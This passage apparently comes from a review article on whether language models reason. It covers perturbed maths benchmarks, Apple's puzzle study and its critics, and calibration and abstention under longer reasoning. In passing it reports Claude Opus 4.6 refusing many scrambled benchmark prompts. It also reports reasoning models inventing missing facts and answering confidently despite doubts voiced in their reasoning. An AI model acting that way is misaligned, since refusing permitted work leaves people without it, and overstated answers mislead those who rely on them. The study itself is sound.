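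Many of the drops are small enough to be due to chance, because a score on 100 questions is imprecise. If o1-preview's true accuracy is 96%, the standard error of its score is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100) ≈ 0.02, or two percentage points, so chance could easily produce a three-point drop. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised a similar statistical objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix that they don't think extensive significance testing adds much to their main point, but conceded that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

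Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the original models, all open. Their analysis allowed for the fact that some templates are harder than others and that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent tests. Only eight models showed a significant change. For five of these, the change disappeared in all four alternative prompt formats tested.

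Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the numbers similar in size. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder without changing the logic, and they accounted for half of the remaining significant results. So some small models depended on irrelevant features of the questions, but the experiment does not support a general claim about language models.

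### Irrelevant details

The drops in the last column of the table are far too large to be due to chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

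Another possible explanation is that the models assumed the detail was there for a reason. People seldom mention the size of five kiwis unless it matters, and schoolbooks seldom include numbers that a pupil should ignore. To test this, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant details, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each detail was irrelevant or whether a sensible reader might take it into account.

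On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions whose added details GPT-5.5 classified as truly irrelevant, it fell by at most two percentage points, and no drop was statistically significant. This was true even of GPT-4o, which had lost 32 points in 2024, so better models can't explain the smaller drop.

The selection of questions weakens this result, because a language model picked the details that it recognised as irrelevant, and other language models could probably recognise them too. When Claude Opus judged the same details, it kept 36% of them instead of 12%, although the drops were still close to zero. Ambiguity also can't excuse every mistake in the original study. One question gave current prices, asked what Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview wrongly reduced the current prices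 by 10%.

The models of 2024 therefore made some real errors of this kind, though fewer than the headline figures suggest. Later models seem to make them less often. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 GSM8K questions. Irrelevant context caused only one of the tested models to collapse, GPT-4o-mini from 2024.

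### Scrambled competition problems

School arithmetic is now so easy for the best models that it may hide weaknesses. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, weaving two problems together, or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo the change, and the mathematics stayed the same.

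GPT-5.4 lost only about 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 8%. Open models lost up to 54% on average, and some failed completely on particular changes. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts, and those refusals don't show whether it could have solved them.

Unscrambling text is an extra task that is harder for a language model than for a person with a pencil, because a token usually covers several letters and a word spelled backwards is split into very different tokens. Golikov and colleagues therefore ran a second test with unaltered text, in which a model had to solve several unrelated problems in one response and only the last one counted. Open models with 7 to 120 billion weights did worse on the last problem than when they solved it alone. The researchers traced this to the models still attending to their earlier solutions while working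 on the last problem.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), which uses problems from a mathematics competition for AI systems, reported in July that frontier models still lose accuracy when someone rephrases a problem, renames its variables or adds a distraction. But these losses are now modest and occur on deliberately awkward problems, so they are weak evidence that a model never follows the logic at all.

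### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published a different kind of test. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, kept the rules of a puzzle the same and made the puzzle longer. If a model has understood a procedure, they reasoned, it should be able to keep applying it. They used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
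- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with similar ordinary models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles where a program checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. On puzzles of medium length, the reasoning models had a clear advantage. On longer puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that length, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left.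 Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely with Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so the 32,767 moves for 15 disks take roughly 330,000 tokens, and Apple had allowed 64,000. Apple later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

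However, length can't explain the main result, because the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solution fits into fewer than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models choose to stop early, since one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the models typically made an illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves, which a choice to stop early wouldn't explain.

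A partial replication supports Apple on this point. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal. The study used only one model and ten attempts per puzzle, but it directly tested whether output length explained the failures.

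Small errors could also add up over a long solution. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete the 31 moves for five disks in 97% of attempts (0.999³¹) and the 255 moves for eight disks in 77%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell much faster, from nearly perfect at five disks to about zero at eight, so a constant error rate doesn't explain the drop. The model also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with 10 (after move 100).

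Some critics blamed the collapse on the random selection of each token. Shojaee and colleagues responded by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. The collapse came slightly earlier. The model failed every attempt at eight disks, where it had succeeded in 18% of attempts with random selection. Randomness is therefore not the main cause, though the most probable token can still be wrong.

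Lawsen's most damaging objection was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, yet Apple had counted every failure on those puzzles against the models. Apple withdrew those cases but pointed out that the models had mostly failed by three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better. It had little trouble with any two-seat puzzle and reliably brought 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat.

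The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs over one at a time, so no actor ever leaves their agent. That takes 197 crossings but only one simple rule. With five pairs and three seats, there are very few ways to succeed, and the model has to find one. The number of moves, which Apple used to compare the puzzles, is therefore a poor measure of how hard they are.

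Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the accuracy precisely. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are standard exercises and probably appear in the training data, so a model can write one without working anything out. They compared this to a student using software in a calculus exam. The comparison is fair, but if the models remembered the procedure, they had the solution even though they failed to list the moves.

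Apple's results show only that reasoning models from 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by writing down each step, even when they knew the procedure. Apple didn't test people, who might also lose track over 255 moves, especially without physical disks. The limitation matters for long tasks, but it concerns executing a plan, and someone can reason well about a plan and still execute it badly.

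### New mathematics and unfamiliar games

In 2026, models solved many problems that nobody had solved before, which they should not be able to do if they could only match problems to solutions from their training data. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

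Other results support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The model also scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, compared with 83% for OpenAI's previous model.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9%. In a run at the highest reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next.

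The score depends heavily on how the model keeps track of a game. The 99.9% comes from a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. When the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things, since the second set-up makes it easier to compare models from different companies. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would do worse too, so the gap reflects memory more than the ability to work out a rule. The games are also much tidier than the real world, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that the model has general intelligence.

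These results are better evidence of reasoning than success on any altered word problem. A model might solve an altered problem by matching it loosely to something familiar, but there was no original to match for a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years.

### Could recognition and search explain the results?

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that they involve reasoning. On this view, the model recognises which steps tend to occur in proofs and uses large amounts of computing power to try huge numbers of combinations, and the proof checker rejects the invalid ones.

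Such a search works only if recognition guides it well. A 100-step proof with ten plausible options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many for any computer to try. The checker can't make up for poor choices, because it only tests whether a step is valid, and most valid steps don't help complete the proof.

The sceptic's account, in which a model combines recognition with search, could be roughly true. AlphaZero worked in a similar way. But recognition here means judging which step will help in a proof that nobody has written, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical ability. Mathematicians also search, by guessing, following a line of thought and going back when it fails.

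Whether this counts as reasoning depends on the definition. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process in which a person or machine uses logical steps to achieve a novel goal. A system that finds a new proof by guided search meets that definition. It also comes close to what Evans and Stanovich call Type 2 thinking if it holds intermediate results in a workspace and explores suppositions that may be false. Shojaee and colleagues mention a deeper objection, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who follows written rules for handling Chinese characters gives sensible replies without understanding any Chinese. If this objection is sound, it applies to any result a machine could produce, so neither puzzles nor proofs can help settle it.

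It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the model. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, as Alpöge put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is therefore evidence about a person and a model working together. Readers also can't tell from a correct proof how it was found. ARC-AGI-3 is more informative on both points, because the model played without human guidance and had no proof checker. Trying actions at random would have taken many more moves than people needed, but the model used about half as many as the median person.

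### Which failures remain

Models that solve hard problems can still fail on easy ones. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on where models go wrong and distinguishes failures that stem from a model's architecture or training and affect many tasks, weaknesses in particular fields, and unstable performance when a task changes slightly. Most of its evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025. The table compares some of the documented failures with results from 2026.

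| Failure in the survey | Results from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant details throw the model off | Strong models lose little or nothing on school problems |
| A change in wording or format lowers accuracy | Losses of about 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and up to 54% for open models |
| Earlier text interferes with later work | Open models do worse on later problems in a series; GPT-6 Astra scores 96% or more at finding the right one of several similar items in very long texts |
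| The model cannot infer a rule from a few examples | GPT-6 Astra scores 95% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles of this kind |
| The model shows human biases or follows misleading suggestions | Misleading hints lowered the accuracy of every model that Avena and colleagues tested |

The survey's pessimistic conclusion about models' ability to infer rules is out of date for the best models. Sensitivity to hints and wording has clearly lasted longer, although changes in wording reduce the strongest models' performance less than that of smaller models.

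Other failures in the survey are harder to judge. One is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned from its training text that A is B may be unable to say what B is. Song and colleagues attribute this to training that always predicts the next word from the words before it. Current language models still generate text in this order, so the cause may persist, although developers can add reversed statements to the training data. The survey also reports that models count badly, make mistakes multiplying large numbers, misjudge what other people believe, and plan physical actions that are impossible. Those findings describe older models and may no longer hold, since the failures in the table have shrunk quickly.

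The survey, like much of the research it covers, doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, because researchers look for failures and publish the ones they find. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may over-represent some kinds of failure.

### Three claims about machine reasoning

People who say that language models "don't really reason" may mean that models never reason, that they reason unevenly, or that they reason differently from people. The evidence supports these claims to very different degrees.

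The claim that models never reason is false if reasoning means using logical steps to solve new problems. It was already doubtful in 2024, when o1-preview handled problems with added conditions that smaller models got wrong, and it is inconsistent with models proving new theorems or succeeding at games whose rules the player has to discover. Defenders can keep the claim by requiring that a reasoner apply rules without error or regardless of how a problem looks, but most people would fail that test on the bat-and-ball problem.

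There is much better evidence that models reason unevenly. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs but couldn't solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Models that can prove theorems are also worse than experts at choosing between research proposals, as Baig, Joren and Benton found in *TASTE* (August 2026). A change to a problem that barely affects the best models may sharply reduce a small open model's accuracy, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. Lists of tasks that models can't do go out of date within a year or two, but models' abilities have so far remained uneven.

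The claim that models reason unlike people is partly right. Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers along parallel pathways, a method schools don't teach, and the models that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested mostly made different errors from those typical of people. Yet both models and people do better on long problems when they can store intermediate results, and GPT-6 Astra's game notes served the same purpose as a person's. Altered problems can't show how fundamental the differences are, because the researchers rarely give the same problems to people.

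The differences matter in practice because people usually infer one ability from another. Someone who can solve a competition problem can nearly always read it backwards, given a pencil and enough time, and someone who can explain the Tower of Hanoi can usually avoid putting a large disk on a small one. With a language model, success on the harder task is a much less reliable sign of success on the easier one.

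## Whether thinking longer makes answers more reliable

Longer reasoning usually makes a language model more accurate, especially in mathematics, but reliability involves more than accuracy. Someone who depends on a model also needs to know whether it would give the same answer again, how likely it is to be wrong, and whether it will indicate when a question has no answer. Longer reasoning can improve one of these aspects of reliability and make another worse.

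### Four things to measure

- Accuracy is the share of answers that are right.
- Consistency is how far a model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again. Answers can vary because the choice of tokens is partly random.
- Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right.
- Abstention is declining to answer, because the question cannot be answered or because the model doesn't know.

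Calibration is the hardest of these to measure, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't show whether "90% sure" was justified. Researchers therefore ask for a confidence with every answer and group together the answers with similar confidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, give the usual formula for expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

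Here *n* is the total number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and its average confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and six are correct. There is only one group, so the error is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. If the model gives ten more answers with 50% confidence and gets five right, these form a second group whose accuracy equals its confidence, and the error over all 20 answers is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

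A model can have a low calibration error even when its stated confidence doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" has an error of zero, but its confidence is the same for every answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling the two apart.

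### Small errors over many steps

If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result, it will complete 100 steps in only 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will complete them in 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to work out how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate *s*, if its accuracy per step is *p*:

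*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of short questions, allows tasks ten times as long.

By the same arithmetic, each extra step in a chain of thought would make the answer less reliable if the model never corrected a mistake and its error rate stayed the same throughout the task. But reasoning models often correct their mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate does not stay the same for models that answer directly.

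In an experiment published in September 2025, researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights on a task designed to require no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the numbers. The models had to answer directly. All but the two smallest were perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

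The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. The more mistakes the conversation contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too got worse when some were wrong. This is probably because models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has begun, so earlier errors make further errors more likely.

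With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were no longer affected by earlier mistakes. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to look for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or each turn may have been almost a fresh start, because the earlier chains of thought had been removed from the conversation. Deleting the history also helped the models that answered directly, so at least some of the benefit may not come from reasoning.

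In another test, the researchers named many words at once and looked for the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and several other large models failed with just two words. With a chain of thought, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 handled 200 words, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, and GPT-5 handled more than 1,000. Taking a majority vote over several attempts helped only slightly, so the models needed more sequential steps, not just more computation.

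This is the clearest case of thinking longer making a model more reliable, but it is an unusually favourable one because every step is the same and the method is clear from the start. GPT-5's 1,000 additions don't show it could carry out a 1,000-step project in which the steps differ and some can't be undone.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for cases where longer reasoning makes answers less reliable. They tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests, so they designed tasks where they expected it to cause trouble.

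They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In some runs they told the model how much to think. In others they let it decide, collected five responses to each question, and compared the longer ones with the shorter ones. The first method is better evidence that length itself makes answers worse, because a model that chooses its own length may write more when an attempt is already going badly.

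| Task | Researchers set the amount of reasoning | Model chose the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant mathematics in the prompt | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was fairly stable | Claude Opus 4 fell by a similar amount; DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant computer code in the prompt | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved | Claude Opus 4 fell less; DeepSeek-R1 was stable |
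| Predicting students' grades from their habits, without examples | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini got worse; other models varied | Mostly no clear change |
| Logic puzzles with many linked clues | Mixed results | Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all got worse |

The counting tasks combine a simple question, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with a distracting statement about probabilities. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, models nearly always got this right. When they reasoned for longer, they tried to use everything in the prompt. Their reasoning sometimes included the simple answer and then returned to the distraction.

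Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One described a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, but the question was how many rooms there were. Models often mentioned the resemblance and tried to solve the famous puzzle instead. Models made a similar mistake on the reversed Monty Hall problem.

The grades task is more interesting because it uses real data and contains no trick. Hours of study were the best predictor of a student's grade, with a correlation of 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions got worse because it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades less well. Including 8 or 16 students' actual grades in the prompt largely solved the problem. Beucler and De Neys make a similar point about people,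 whose deliberation is limited by what they have to reason with.

The researchers chose these tasks because longer reasoning does harm on them, so the results can't show how often that happens in ordinary use. The models also date from 2025, and stronger models have since become much better at ignoring irrelevant details.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, February 2026) found mixed results for social reasoning. It compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. The hardest test, HiToM, has stories in which characters move objects and mislead one another. Its questions can go four levels deep, asking where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth will look. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort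 to 69.3% at the highest. On a test based on conversations, effort made almost no difference to the OpenAI models. On the third test, which covers a wide range of mental states, the reasoning models did better than the ordinary models from the same families.

The HiToM result may be partly an artefact of the output limit. Gong and colleagues limited most models to 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were concentrated at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. Some of those responses may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. That would also help explain why Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. If the limit applied to o3's hidden reasoning as well, its decline at high effort may also be partly an artefact.

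### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose both answer ten yes-or-no questions many times. Model A is always right on six of them and always wrong on the other four, while model B is right 60% of the time on every question, more or less at random. Both are 60% accurate, but a majority vote over 11 attempts would raise model B's accuracy to about 75% and leave model A's at 60%.

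Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of failure with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, model B's average on each question is 0.6. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and together they make up its error rate of 0.40. The share of the error that comes from variance, 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%, is what the researchers call error incoherence. Model A's error incoherence is zero, because it makes the same mistakes every time. (Their main results use a logarithmic version of the formula, but the squared version led to the same conclusions.)

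In January 2026, researchers reported results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were most incoherent on the questions the models reasoned about for longest, partly because those questions are harder. But when the researchers split the responses to each science question into a longer and a shorter half, errors were still clearly more incoherent in the longer half, although the two halves were similarly accurate.

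By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy on the science questions, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of thought is therefore a warning sign of errors, but not necessarily their cause. A model may write more on a particular attempt because its reasoning has gone wrong, whereas a larger budget gives it more room to correct mistakes.

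Combining several answers reduces inconsistency more dependably than thinking longer does. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. This works for questions that one can ask again, but it is much less useful once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

Hägele and colleagues expect that as AI systems take on longer tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is thin. Error incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while both kinds of error become rarer, and the remaining bias could still be dangerous. The tasks also had clear right answers. The researchers themselves worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model towards a badly chosen goal.

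### Confidence and missing facts

People tend to become more confident in an answer when they have longer to think, even if the answer doesn't change. In June 2025, Mei and colleagues asked whether this was also true of reasoning models. They first measured the calibration of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the harder tests, the models' stated confidence was usually above 85%, including when they were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated overall.

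The researchers could vary reasoning effort only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Averaged over all the tests, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, though the paper's headline claim of growing overconfidence tends to obscure this. The benefit came where extra reasoning produced more right answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% between low and high effort, and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did.

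The researchers also picked out the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 percentage points between low and high effort, and Claude's rose by 2. So on questions the models never got right, more reasoning tended to make them more confident in their wrong answers.

The contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA arises because reasoning can derive an answer that the question implies, but can't supply a fact the model never learned. In a mathematics problem, enough correct steps will reach the answer. If the model never learned the date of a little-known event, reasoning can only help it rule out some possibilities or make a better guess. A long chain of thought can still produce reasons for a particular guess, and the model may treat those reasons as evidence.

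*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, August 2025) tested this more directly. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, labels many statements in its reports with scientists' confidence in them, from "low" to "very high". The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to restore them. They also asked models to classify substances and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer.

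Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right climate label 41.7% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% with 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget, 24,576 tokens. With only 300 statements, the initial gain could easily be due to chance. The amount by which the model overstated the scientists' confidence increased more, from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens. On the cancer task, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

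Access to a search engine made far more difference than any amount of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate labels was 48.7% with reasoning alone and 89.3% with search. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models lack information more than they lack reasoning ability, which is reasonable for a task like this. But the IPCC prints the labels next to the statements in reports available online, so the model could have looked up the labels instead of weighing the evidence. The 89.3% may therefore overstate how much search would help with a question that nobody has already answered.

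The study also differs from a usual test of calibration, because the models estimated how confident climate scientists are rather than how likely their own answers were to be right. A model could do this badly and still be well calibrated about its own answers.

### Questions that have no answer

A vet prescribes a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give. The chatbot should ask what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) uses this example to introduce a collection of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out a necessary detail or rest on a false assumption, and others ask about things nobody knows. The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

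To isolate the effect of training a model to reason, researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were a version of Llama 3.3 trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5. They abstained 24% less on average, and were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, where they were otherwise stronger. When the researchers removed essential information from a problem, the reasoning models often made up the missing part and solved the problem anyway.

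The well-known 24% figure rests on just two pairs of models. Longer reasoning either worsened s1.1's results or failed to improve them, with similar results for the Llama model and mixed results for o1. The chains of thought often contained doubts that didn't appear in the final answer, so in many cases the model had generated a good reason to abstain but answered anyway.

The way developers train reasoning models makes this unsurprising. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a wild guess scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this explanation in Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages and got worse after reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

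Newer models show that the damage isn't inevitable. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, August 2026) tested 16 models that can interpret video. It used 1,404 pairs of videos and questions about simple simulated physical events, such as dice tumbling or a ball falling through rows of pegs. In each pair, one item had a definite answer. The other didn't, because a wall hid the outcome, the video stopped before the event was over, or the question made no sense. The table shows how often models abstained on the unanswerable items, first with ordinary instructions and then when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

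| Model | Ordinary instructions: less → more reasoning | Told to say "I don't know": less → more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% → 49% | 63% → 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 30% | 86% → 83% |
| GPT-5, medium and high effort | 9% → 10% | 57% → 57% |
| Qwen3-VL | 38% → 29% | 66% → 74% |

Reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5, and made Qwen3-VL worse under ordinary instructions. Pramono and colleagues infer that the effect depends on how developers trained the model to reason. The two Qwen3-VL versions they compared were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

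The instructions had a larger effect than the reasoning in every comparison. When told it could say "I don't know", the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained more often than the ordinary version, reversing the earlier result. It also declined to answer slightly more of the questions that did have answers, 5.5% compared with 1.4% before. The models seem to have been able to tell the two kinds of question apart even without the instruction. In a smaller Qwen3-VL model, simple predictors trained on its internal activity could often distinguish answerable from unanswerable videos, even though the model itself rarely abstained.

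AbstentionBench also found that a suitable instruction helped both ordinary and reasoning models. Anyone who uses a model for questions that may have no answer can therefore add such an instruction without waiting for better training.

### Training models to report their confidence

A developer can make a model better calibrated by rewarding it for accurate confidence as well as for right answers. The usual reward subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time. If it always says "90%", its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it always says "60%", the penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Any other number would give a larger penalty, so the model gets the highest reward by stating its true chance of being right.

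In June 2026, Finlay and colleagues at Cohere Labs applied this idea twice in each response. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve a problem like this, so the training target is its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it can take its reasoning into account, so the target is whether that particular answer is right. If three of four attempts succeed, for example, the initial confidence should be 75% in all four, and the final confidence should be 100% in the three successful attempts and 0% in the other. The initial confidence might also help a system decide how much reasoning a question needs.

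The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion weights, on mathematics problems. The table gives the smaller model's calibration error on new mathematics problems and on three other tests. The middle column shows the lowest error among methods that prompt for confidence only once.

| Test | Rewarded only for right answers | Best method with one confidence figure | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
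| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.093 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.296 |

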